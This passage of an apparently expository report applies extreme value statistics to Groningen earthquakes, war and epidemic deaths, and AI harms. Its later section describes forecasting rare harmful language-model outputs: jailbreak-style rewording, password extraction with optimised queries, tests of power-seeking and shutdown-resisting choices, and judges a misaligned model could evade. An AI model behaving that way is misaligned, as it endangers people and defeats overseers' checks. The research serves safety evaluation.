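| Truncated GPD, fitted to magnitude | 3.77 | 4.04 |
| Kijko–Sellevoll, which assumes the truncated Gutenberg-Richter law | 3.77 | 4.32 |
| A weighted average of the ranked magnitudes | 3.68 | 4.50 |

The point estimates differ by a factor of 1.8 in energy, but the upper bounds differ by a factor of six. Beirlant and colleagues used 90% bounds because the bound based on the Gutenberg-Richter law is infinite at 95%.

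The point estimates agree closely, but this is not strong evidence that the maximum is near 3.8, because every method starts from the same few large earthquakes. If β is 2.12, the chance that none of 250 earthquakes would exceed 3.6 is about 5% with no maximum and about 8% with a maximum of 4.5, so the record is little help in distinguishing them. In simulations with a true maximum of 4.5, every method except Kijko–Sellevoll underestimated the maximum on average. The upper bounds also fell below the true maximum more often than they should have, especially when that maximum was high.

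Beirlant and colleagues found the general endpoint estimator of Fraga Alves and colleagues volatile and considered it unsuitable for truncated distributions. With a β of 2.12 and k of 50 or more, the estimator typically adds about 0.16 to the largest observed magnitude, giving a maximum of about 3.76, whether or not magnitudes have an upper limit.

An ordinary GPD gives a much higher maximum. Yue and colleagues fitted one to 989 earthquakes from 1995 to early 2024, including many small ones that became detectable when the sensor network improved. They estimated ξ at −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.08) and the maximum at about 5.7. An earthquake that large would release roughly 900 times as much energy as one of magnitude 3.77. The truncated law stops abruptly, while the GPD tapers off gradually, and there are no earthquakes above 3.6 to show which is right.

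Errors in the recorded magnitudes add to the uncertainty. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these errors and for the changing stress in the reservoir. It estimates ξ at −0.083 (−0.140 to −0.012), compared with −0.101 when measurement error is ignored. The whole interval is below zero, which supports a finite maximum. But if the scale parameter is held fixed, the maximum is about seven times as far above the threshold when ξ is −0.012 as when it is −0.083, so the data hardly restrict its value.

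### The case for prior information

If the earthquake record cannot determine the maximum magnitude, combining the record with a prior distribution based on what geologists know about faults makes sense. Raschke tested this approach on simulated records of 4,000 earthquakes, where the true maximum magnitudes had a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75. A standard method without a prior had a typical error of 0.92 magnitude units, and the usual Bayesian method reduced the error to 0.51.

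However, a prior pulls estimates towards its centre, so the Bayesian method overestimates low maximums and underestimates high ones. Underestimating is worse for safety, although Raschke notes that overestimating one hazard can divert money from others. The simulation also gave the method the correct prior, which no analyst has in practice. In a separate example, shifting the centre of the prior by 0.25 changed some estimates by more than 0.2.

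In a 2025 study, Yue and colleagues combined the experts' 2022 distribution with the generalised Pareto distribution. Without the experts' distribution, 14% of the maximums they estimated by resampling the record were above the experts' highest value. They therefore penalised high estimates according to how implausible the experts considered them. In simulations with a true maximum of 5.74, a light penalty reduced the typical error from 1.05 to 0.67, but a heavy one raised it to 1.15 because it pushed the estimates too low.

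Using a little expert knowledge therefore seems worthwhile, provided the experts are roughly right, but at Groningen they disagree. Bommer, van Elk and Zoback, in *Estimating the maximum magnitude of induced earthquakes in the Groningen gas field*, argue that the 2022 distribution is too high, and especially that it makes triggered earthquakes outside the reservoir too likely. Vlek (2025), in *Comment on “Estimating the Maximum Magnitude of Induced Earthquakes”*, accepts that there are good reasons to revise it, but stresses that the maximum comes from a changing source. For AI incidents, experts have nothing like the thickness of the reservoir from which to calculate a limit, so a prior would rest much more on opinion.

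### The largest earthquake to expect in a period

An alternative is to estimate the largest earthquake likely to happen within a given period. Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013) developed this approach in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, and Zöller and Holschneider applied it to Groningen in 2016. The estimate depends on how many earthquakes happen in the period as well as on the largest possible magnitude.

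Under the Gutenberg-Richter law with β = 2.12, the largest of the next 10 or 250 earthquakes above magnitude 1.5 has a 10% chance of exceeding the magnitude shown in the next table.

| True maximum | Next 10 earthquakes | Next 250 earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.58 | 4.40 |
| 6.5 | 3.65 | 5.14 |
| No limit | 3.65 | 5.17 |

The maximum possible magnitude hardly matters for the next ten earthquakes, so someone planning for a short period can largely avoid the argument about it. Over 250 earthquakes, a maximum of 4.5 would make a substantial difference, but a maximum of 6.5 would make almost none. An insurer who took this approach to AI systems would have to forecast the number of incidents and assume a tail distribution for their severity.

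Building codes commonly use the 475-year level, which has about a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Yue and colleagues (2026) estimated this level at magnitude 4.67 for Groningen, with a 95% interval from 4.14 to 5.58. This level is easier to estimate than the largest possible earthquake, but it is still far from settled, because the ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 140 in energy. The estimate also uses average earthquake rates from 1995 to early 2024, which may be too high now that gas production has ended.

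### The record up to 2026

The Dutch government closed the field in October 2023, citing the threat of larger earthquakes if extraction continued. According to Hart van Nederland's *Zwaarste aardbeving sinds maart in Groningen* (2026), the number of earthquakes fell from a peak of 133 in 2013 to 42 in 2024 and 37 in 2025, with 20 in 2026 up to 21 August. Better sensors now detect smaller earthquakes, so worse detection is unlikely to explain the decline.

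On 21 August 2026 an earthquake with a preliminary magnitude of 2.8 struck near the villages of Rottum and Zandeweer. It was the strongest in the region since a magnitude 3.0 earthquake in March near Assen, south of the field. KNMI (2026) recorded magnitudes of 2.0 at Uithuizen on 22 November and 1.7 at Loppersum on 1 December, but both are automatic results that a seismologist has yet to check.

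The Huizinge earthquake is still the largest on record at Groningen, more than 14 years later. That is compatible with a maximum magnitude of 3.8, but also with a much higher one, because there have been fewer earthquakes and so fewer chances of a large one. Closing the field has probably reduced the size of the largest earthquake to expect over the next decade, even if the largest possible one is the same. But the danger may not have ended with production. Boitz and colleagues note that at some energy projects the largest earthquake came after operations had stopped.

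## Deaths in wars and pandemics, where the limit is known beforehand

The number of deaths cannot exceed the world population of about eight billion. Nobody disputes this limit, whereas experts disagree about how large an earthquake the faults at Groningen could produce. Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, devised a way to build the limit into the analysis of wars and epidemics. They needed to include it because the tails looked so heavy that the expected number of deaths would otherwise be infinite.

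### Averages that look infinite

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The deadliest was the Second World War, with about 73 million deaths. They fitted a GPD to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), they studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. For the 25 with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52.

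Both estimates are above 1, which implies an infinite mean, so the average does not converge as more records are added. If ξ is 1.5, collecting ten times as many records typically triples the average, because a few new extreme events add more deaths than all the earlier records combined. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of all the deaths in the epidemic data.

The evidence for an infinite mean is much stronger for wars than for epidemics. The 95% interval for ξ for epidemics runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, so it includes values for which the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could lead to the conclusion that the mean is finite.

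A separate dataset of wars gives a similar result. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a power law in battle deaths with α = 0.53, or a ξ of about 1.9, for the larger of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It suggests that the tail is heavy because of how wars escalate. In wars since 1946, annual deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor, and a few such rises in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states showed no such tendency. Cirillo and Taleb's record includes both kinds of war, so it combines distributions with different tails.

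### Removing the limit and putting it back

The mean number of deaths can't be infinite, because an average can't exceed the largest possible value. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity, fit a tail with no upper limit on the new scale, and then convert the results back.

Let Y be the number of deaths, L the smallest toll in the analysis and H the world population. Suppose that, once t people have died, the next death counts as H/(H − t) on the new scale. This is almost exactly one at first, but it grows without limit as the number of survivors approaches zero. Adding up the deaths from L to Y gives

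z = L + ∫ H/(H − t) dt = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where the integral runs from L to Y and the logarithm is natural. At Y = L, z is also L, and as Y approaches H, z goes to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb call z the dual variable. Solving for Y reverses the transformation:

Y = H − (H − L)e^((L − z)/H).

However large z is, Y stays below H. The next table uses H = 8 billion and an L small enough to ignore.

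| Deaths (Y) | Dual value (z) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 50.16 million | 0.3% |
| 137.5 million (the Black Death) | 138.7 million | 0.9% |
| 1 billion | 1.07 billion | 7% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 billion | 39% |
| 7.9 billion | 35 billion | 344% |

The transformation barely changes any death toll on record, so the fitted tail is nearly the same with or without it. This holds even when the tolls are scaled up to the 2015 world population, which brings them closer to the limit. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed about 19% of the people then alive, equivalent to about 1.4 billion in 2015. With the scaled tolls, the estimate of ξ was 1.587 before the transformation and 1.592 after. The data therefore provide almost no information about the limit, which matters only when the analyst extrapolates beyond the data.

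Methods that estimate the limit from the data do badly here. The k = 3 formula of Fraga Alves and Neves, applied to the six deadliest epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list, gives a maximum of about 147 million deaths, and no choice of k gives more than 168 million. The true maximum for an epidemic may be well below eight billion, but few people would accept that an epidemic can't kill 2% or 3% of humanity when the Black Death killed about a third.

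Cirillo and Taleb used the limit to calculate a finite average, which they call the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data:

| Record | Threshold | Average above it in the record | Shadow mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, scaled to the 2015 population | 145,000 deaths | 17.7 million | 36.9 million |
| Epidemics, unscaled | 200,000 deaths | 13.9 million | 20.1 million |

Both shadow means are well above the averages in the record because they allow for events larger than any so far. They also depend on the limit, though not very strongly. Raising H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean for wars to 40.4 million.

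The figure for epidemics may be much too low. The paper's formula produces it only with the scale parameter for the tail of all 72 epidemics, about 0.21 million. The average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths should use the scale estimated from those larger epidemics, 1.17 million, which gives about 57 million deaths.

### Whether the deaths follow a power law

Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) and found that a lognormal distribution fits all of them well, while a power law fits only the deadliest 43 or so. A lognormal belongs to the Gumbel domain, so its ξ is zero.

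A standard test found no significant advantage for the lognormal over the power law among the 21 deadliest epidemics. But when Corral simulated ten sets of 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal, every set had a tail that passed as a power law, and these tails contained 23 events on average. So passing as a power law is only weak evidence that a tail follows one.

The estimate of ξ also falls as the threshold rises, from about 2.9 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 2.2 for those with more than 360,000, and to below 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal should produce this decline, whereas the estimate should stay roughly constant for a true power law.

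Corral also points out that the Hill estimator, which Cirillo and Taleb used in one of their plots, can't give a zero or negative ξ, so a positive result is no evidence of a heavy tail. This objection is weaker against their main estimate, because they fitted a GPD, which can have a negative ξ, and their estimate was three standard errors above zero. However, a GPD fitted to a lognormal as wide as Corral's would also give a positive ξ at any threshold that leaves enough epidemics to analyse.

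The data have gaps as well. They include only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 from 2008 onwards. Corral lists ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people. The data also include Covid-19 with only the 133,500 deaths known in April 2020, which puts it below the threshold for the tail. The official toll later passed seven million.

Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of ξ stayed above 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and when they left out up to seven epidemics at a time. These tests are reassuring about errors in individual tolls, but Corral is right that resampling can't correct a bias in which epidemics historians recorded.

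The closest thing to a reply predates Corral's papers and was addressed to other critics. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues had argued that studying only large epidemics was selection bias. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) responded that extreme value theory deliberately studies the extremes, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics still gave α below 1. They also thought the list probably included most epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, but that is hard to reconcile with Corral's Spanish examples.

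A lognormal tail would not make epidemics much less dangerous. Under Corral's fit, the expected toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people is about 109 million, compared with an average of 21 million for the 18 such epidemics on record. A lognormal has no upper limit either, so this argument concerns only how quickly the tail falls.

### Whether the transformation is justified

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, accepts the power law for the sake of argument and criticises the transformation. Many other formulas leave small tolls unchanged and keep large ones below the world population, and nothing in the data favours Cirillo and Taleb's. Corral calculated the average toll above 200,000 deaths under several alternatives, all with α = 0.62 and a world population of eight billion:

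| What happens to the power law at high tolls | Average toll |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| A similar transformation that takes effect earlier | 3.9 million |
| A sharp cut-off at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| All larger values moved to exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| An exponential decline on a scale of 8 billion | 16.3 million |
| An exponential decline on a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |

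The highest average is 11 times the lowest, although all six tails start from the same power law.

Corral also calls the transformation unphysical, because it moves much of the probability that an unlimited power law assigns to tolls above eight billion to just below eight billion. In this example, about one in 1,800 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill at least 7.9 billion people. With a sharp cut-off, about one in 91,000 would. There is no obvious reason why an epidemic that has killed seven billion people should be so likely to kill nearly everyone else. The transformed tail also drops so abruptly near the limit that it belongs to none of the three domains.

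*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) had already argued against a sharp cut-off, saying that it creates a "cliff" in the distribution and gives a higher average than their transformation. In Corral's comparison, the cut-off gives the lower average, 18.3 million against 26.5 million for the transformation. The transformation is convenient, because the analyst can apply it to the data before estimating anything and then use standard software, but that is not a reason to believe the result.

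Corral would prefer to derive the limit from how epidemics spread. In many models from statistical physics, the largest outbreak grows more slowly than the population, so the world population may be far above any toll an epidemic could reach. To find the real limit this way, researchers would need to know where the victims of past epidemics died, so that they could compare outbreaks in regions of different sizes, but the historical data give only one total per epidemic.

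Data from more epidemics similar to those on record would not soon show which of Corral's alternatives is right, because most of them are nearly identical up to a billion deaths. A sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of including one that large, and an even chance would require about 3,500 epidemics. Yet these unseen events largely determine the average death toll. With the sharp cut-off, about 80% of the average comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death.

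Corral concludes that calculating such averages is pointless and that risk managers should use other measures. The two sides disagree less on this than their papers suggest. Cirillo and Taleb themselves say that virtually no finite sample can distinguish a tail with a remote limit from one with no limit. Taleb and colleagues advise against forecasting the mean and consider ξ more informative, but Corral's results suggest that 72 epidemics don't determine ξ well either.

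Forecasts of very large wars depend on the same kind of extrapolation. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports Clauset's estimate of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths, about 60 times as many as in the Second World War. The median wait is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 years and a 5% chance of more than 11,000. The estimate assumes that the absence of very large wars since 1945 does not reflect a lasting change.

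### Events that leave nobody to record them

A record of deaths can't include an event that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads researchers to systematically underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Researchers estimate these risks from how often such events have happened, but if one had ruled out observers, nobody would be here to count it.

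Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that these unobservable histories create a bias like survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that survived. One reason to doubt the claim is that our survival is evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose that risk is either 1% or 0.01% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries would be about 37% in the first case and 99% in the second, so our survival favours the lower risk by nearly three to one. Those who argue for a bias treat survival as uninformative, because nobody could have observed anything else. Whether that is legitimate depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers still dispute.

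Neither view makes the record more useful for finding a maximum, because the largest recorded toll will always be below the world population. If extinction-level wars and epidemics are as rare as the fitted tails imply, a record of a few hundred events would almost certainly contain none, with or without this effect.

Losing only some of the witnesses can also leave gaps in the data. Cirillo and Taleb's data on wars include no conflicts among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, because no sources survive. Cirillo and Taleb assume that historians have not missed a war with a million or more deaths, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa. This is plausible for recent centuries, but less certain for the earliest ones.

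### Which AI harms have a natural limit

The number of deaths in an AI incident can't exceed the world population. The same limit applies to any other count of distinct people, such as the number injured or deceived, but not to counts of things, such as fake images. Because the limit is the same for every AI system, it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a medical chatbot needs stricter rules than a delivery robot.

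The limit is more relevant to mild harms than to deaths. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 243 million people in the US use chatbots weekly. If a fault caused chatbots to give all of them slightly misleading advice, it would affect about 3% of the world's population and most of the US population. In a record of such faults, the tail might bend as it approached the number of users. A similar bend is unlikely in a record of deaths, because the largest tolls so far are in the hundreds.

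The limit on a financial loss depends on whose loss is counted. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, applied their transformation to banks' losses from fraud, failed systems and similar causes, with the value of the bank as H. For the owners of a bank worth $10 billion, a $15 billion loss is no worse than a $10 billion one. But they exclude losses that spread to others, which could be most of the harm from AI. A small developer might be worth $50 million, while a fault in its software could cost its customers billions. The developer's value limits what its shareholders can lose and roughly what victims can recover from it, but not the total damage.

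Contracts can also set limits. Taleb and Cirillo note that a reinsurance contract almost always has a maximum claim, but that a reinsurer can hold many contracts exposed to the same source of risk. If 1,000 policies each cover up to $10 million and all depend on one foundation model, a single defect in that model could cost up to $10 billion.

For society as a whole, the obvious limit on losses is the value of everything people own, which is hundreds of trillions of dollars. That is roughly ten thousand times the low tens of billions that Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb. But this limit depends on what counts as a loss. Existing wealth doesn't include future income, or the value that governments put on lives when they assess regulations. At $10 million per life, close to the figure US agencies use, the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of $80,000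 trillion, far more than the value of all the property in the world.

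## Forecasting the worst output of a language model

Data on the worst outputs of a language model are much easier to collect than records of incidents, because a developer can test the model on as many inputs as its budget allows. Researchers usually score each input by the probability that it leads to a bad output. A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is known beforehand, as it is for deaths. Developers want to know how close a model will come to that limit when it answers billions of queries instead of the few thousand in a typical test.

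### Scoring queries that never failed in a test

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. A query that got only refusals in a test may still have a p well above zero.

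Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models often answer a request safely in one try but harmfully at least once in thousands. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose each word at random in proportion to the probabilities, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

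Estimating p by counting bad outputs takes many samples, since 100 tries will rarely produce an output with a probability of one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by calculating the exact probability of one fixed sentence that contains harmful information. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as counting.

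### How the forecast works

Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. They take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score above each one. They then fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they extend the line to the point where S is 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability.

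In terms of p, the straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line assumes that it will keep doing so:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast of the highest probability |
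|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% |

The forecasts approach 100% but never reach it. As p approaches 1, −log p approaches zero and ψ goes to infinity, so the transformation removes the upper limit, much as Cirillo and Taleb's transformation removed the limit set by the world population. On the new scale, the line describes an exponential tail, which belongs to the Gumbel domain and has no endpoint.

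Converted back to probabilities, the line gives S = e^b(−log p)^|a|. When p is close to 1, −log p is almost equal to 1 − p, so S is proportional to (1 − p)^|a|. This tail is in the Weibull domain, with an endpoint of exactly 1 and ξ = −1/|a|, or about −0.18 in the example. The method fixes this endpoint and estimates only how quickly the tail approaches it.

The method can't detect a cap on elicitation probability below 100%. Suppose the model's safety training keeps the probability at or below 1% for every query. If the highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 0.01%, the results would probably look the same with or without this cap. The forecast would pass 1% before 100,000 queries and keep rising. Overestimating the risk is the safer error, but a developer couldn't use the method to show that the cap exists.

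Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel form partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which a model's error falls predictably as developers add computing power. They see drawing more queries and keeping the worst as a kind of optimisation too. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't test for one. They leave for later work the question of which extreme value distribution fits each set of scores.

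### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 queries designed to get the answer. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

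The next table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |

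The line did better in every row, which supports using only the extremes. But a typical error of a factor of 47 is large. About 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Larger tests also helped, and the average error was smallest with 1,000 queries.

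The last row comes from a different experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. One option in each question was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The errors were probably small partly because many of the true probabilities were close to 1, so a forecast could not be much too high. Where no instructions in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5.

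Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to real misuse. They sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the correct instructions. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest probability in the test was used as the forecast.

A harmful output can be likely even when the forecast for the worst query is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the combined chance separately, for up to 500,000 queries.

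All these results assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but people who want harmful information change their wording until something works. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that rewording could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. A test with one wording per request could easily miss a dangerous wording.

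Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among unseen queries, but without fitting a tail. They estimated the distribution of elicitation probabilities directly from 30% of the rewordings and raised it to the power n, as in the basic formula for a maximum. The predictions for the other 70% were accurate, but nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so the unseen queries closely resembled the tested ones. The method also gives a zero chance that any unseen query is worse than the worst tested one, although with a random split there was about a 70% chance that the worst rewording was among the unseen ones.

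### Why the forecasts go wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error of the Jones method into noise, curvature of the tail, and kinds of input missing from the test.

The noise comes from the positions of the top test scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as if about one query in 1,000 would exceed it, but the true share varies from test to test. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from the scale of the tail. With ten scores and the usual estimates of S, the noise tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast equals the highest score to expect from 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment has. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

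Curvature makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential on the ψ scale, and too low if the tail is heavier.

The forecast is too low when the test leaves out kinds of input that appear in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a game where a model knows a secret password and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the queries contain text that an algorithm has optimised to break the model. A test of 44 queries has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 almost always contains at least one. Fitting a GPD instead of a line wouldn't solve the problem, because the test scores hold no information about the missing queries. Rare groups in a mixed record of incidents cause the same problem.

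The forecasts were also too low on real queries. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users. The score was the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested 11 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the median forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true value, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend as models got larger.

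These figures probably make the method look worse than it usually is, because they come from the deployment size where it did worst on each model. Schwarzer and Niekum also used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half as many as Jones and colleagues' smallest test. But the direction of the error matters for safety, and these forecasts were too low. Noise tends to push the forecast up, so something else must have outweighed it.

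Using a larger test could turn an underestimate into an overestimate. For one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the offensive-word score for deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

Forecasts may be too high if the scores have an upper limit that the test scores are too low to show. Schwarzer and Niekum computed four scores from WildChat conversations, including the length and toxicity of the text. For three of them, the average forecast was well above the value expected from noise and curvature. The highest deployment scores may have been close to a limit. Samples from a uniform distribution, which has a limit, gave a similar excess. But the results varied too much with test size to confirm this explanation.

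### Training a model so that its failures are predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution changes the model and keeps the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. They let a query's score influence training only in ways that would lower that score.

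In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the password secret, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6. The highest probability of revealing the password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, where an AI agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to improve the agent's performance cut it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, their method cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

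It is less clear that training made the tail easier to extrapolate. If training squeezes the high scores closer together, the forecast error shrinks even when the shape of the tail is no better. In a harder version of the password game, the squared error fell by a factor of 185, but after adjusting for this squeezing, the error was five times larger than before training. A gentler method that limits both squeezing and other changes to the model improved the forecast by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the adjustment. This gain is much smaller, but it is better evidence that training can straighten a tail.

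A predictable model isn't necessarily safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without the restriction on scores and always used the same split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

When Schwarzer and Niekum first trained on the toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved in all 12 runs, and the chance of an offensive first word fell by dozens of orders of magnitude. But the models they checked could no longer answer ordinary questions, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. With the gentler method, a small model still answered normally, and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2.

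### Risk scores and the severity of harm

A risk score measures how likely a bad output is, not how much harm an incident does, so ranking queries by risk score doesn't rank them by severity. A reply that begins with an offensive word may hurt nobody even if it is 90% likely, whereas a one-in-a-million answer could help someone kill many people. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that their offensive-word score doesn't measure the harm of a whole response.

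A forecast can also be wrong because of how it defines a bad output. Jones and colleagues' main score is the probability of one particular sentence, so it misses outputs that give the same information in different words. Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and they warn that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could evade them.

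Harm also depends on who acts on the output and what systems it can affect, so outputs with the same score can do different amounts of harm. A wrong drug dose does no harm if a nurse notices it, but could kill a patient if software sends it straight to a pump. Instructions for a weapon are more dangerous if the reader has the materials and skill to follow them.

A simple formula shows how much the score leaves out. For a given kind of bad output, the expected number of incidents with severity above x is

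(expected number of bad outputs) × (share that lead to an incident) × P(severity > x, given an incident).

The forecasts in this section estimate only the number of bad outputs. Suppose a model is likely to produce 100 of them in a year and one in 100 leads to an incident. The developer should expect about one incident, but can't tell from these forecasts whether it will cost $1,000 or $1 billion.

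Making bad outputs rarer doesn't lower the upper endpoint of severity either. Halving their number halves the expected number of incidents of every size, but the worst possible incident stays the same unless its probability falls to exactly zero. Still, if the chance of an output really falls by 40 orders of magnitude, nobody needs to plan for it in practice. This protects only against the outputs and kinds of query that the score covers.

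Some other recent work applies extreme value theory to quantities closer to severity. Schwarzer and Niekum cite Davar and colleagues (2025) and Gao and colleagues (2025), who used it to limit rare, very large costs when training AI agents by trial and error. These costs are amounts, but the designer of the training task defines them. Atienza and colleagues (2025) instead used the theory to detect unusual or deliberately misleading inputs to a classifier.

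Better incident reports could help connect scores with harm. If a report recorded the query, the model version and the loss, the developer could calculate the elicitation probability and check whether queries with higher scores tend to cause larger losses. This would work only when someone can trace the harm to an output. To study misuse, researchers could give some volunteers access to the model's answers and others only ordinary sources, then compare how often each group completes a harmless task that requires skills similar to those the misuse would require. This would help estimate the share of bad outputs that lead to an incident, but not the size of the incident.

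For AI agents, testers could measure losses directly. They could run an agent many times in a simulated copy of a company's systems and record how much money it loses or how many files it deletes. Schwarzer and Niekum's grid experiment is a very simple version of this, since it scores the agent by how far it falls short of the best possible result. An analyst could then fit a GPD to the losses and estimate an endpoint. Collecting enough exceedances to detect a bounded tail might take days of computing, rather than the decades it might take to observe enough real incidents.

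The result would depend on how realistic the simulation is. If the testers cap the balance of the agent's account, the data may show a clear limit on losses that comes from the cap. The simulation would also leave out losses that spread to customers or other companies unless the testers included them. An insurer could compare the simulated losses with actual claims, but at first it would have enough claims to check only the small and medium-sized losses.

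## Insurance models that assume the tail of cyber and AI losses

An insurer has to set a premium before the largest claims arrive. There are too few AI claims to estimate the shape of the tail, so anyone who prices AI risk today has to assume it. If the assumed tail is heavy enough, the premium depends mostly on the largest loss it includes.

### Why the premium depends on the bound

Suppose every loss is at least 1 and losses follow a power law with tail exponent α = 0.5, so the chance of a loss above x is 1/√x. Without an upper limit, the mean is infinite. If no loss can exceed H, the density between 1 and H is ½x^(−3/2), divided by 1 − 1/√H so that the probabilities add up to one. The mean is then

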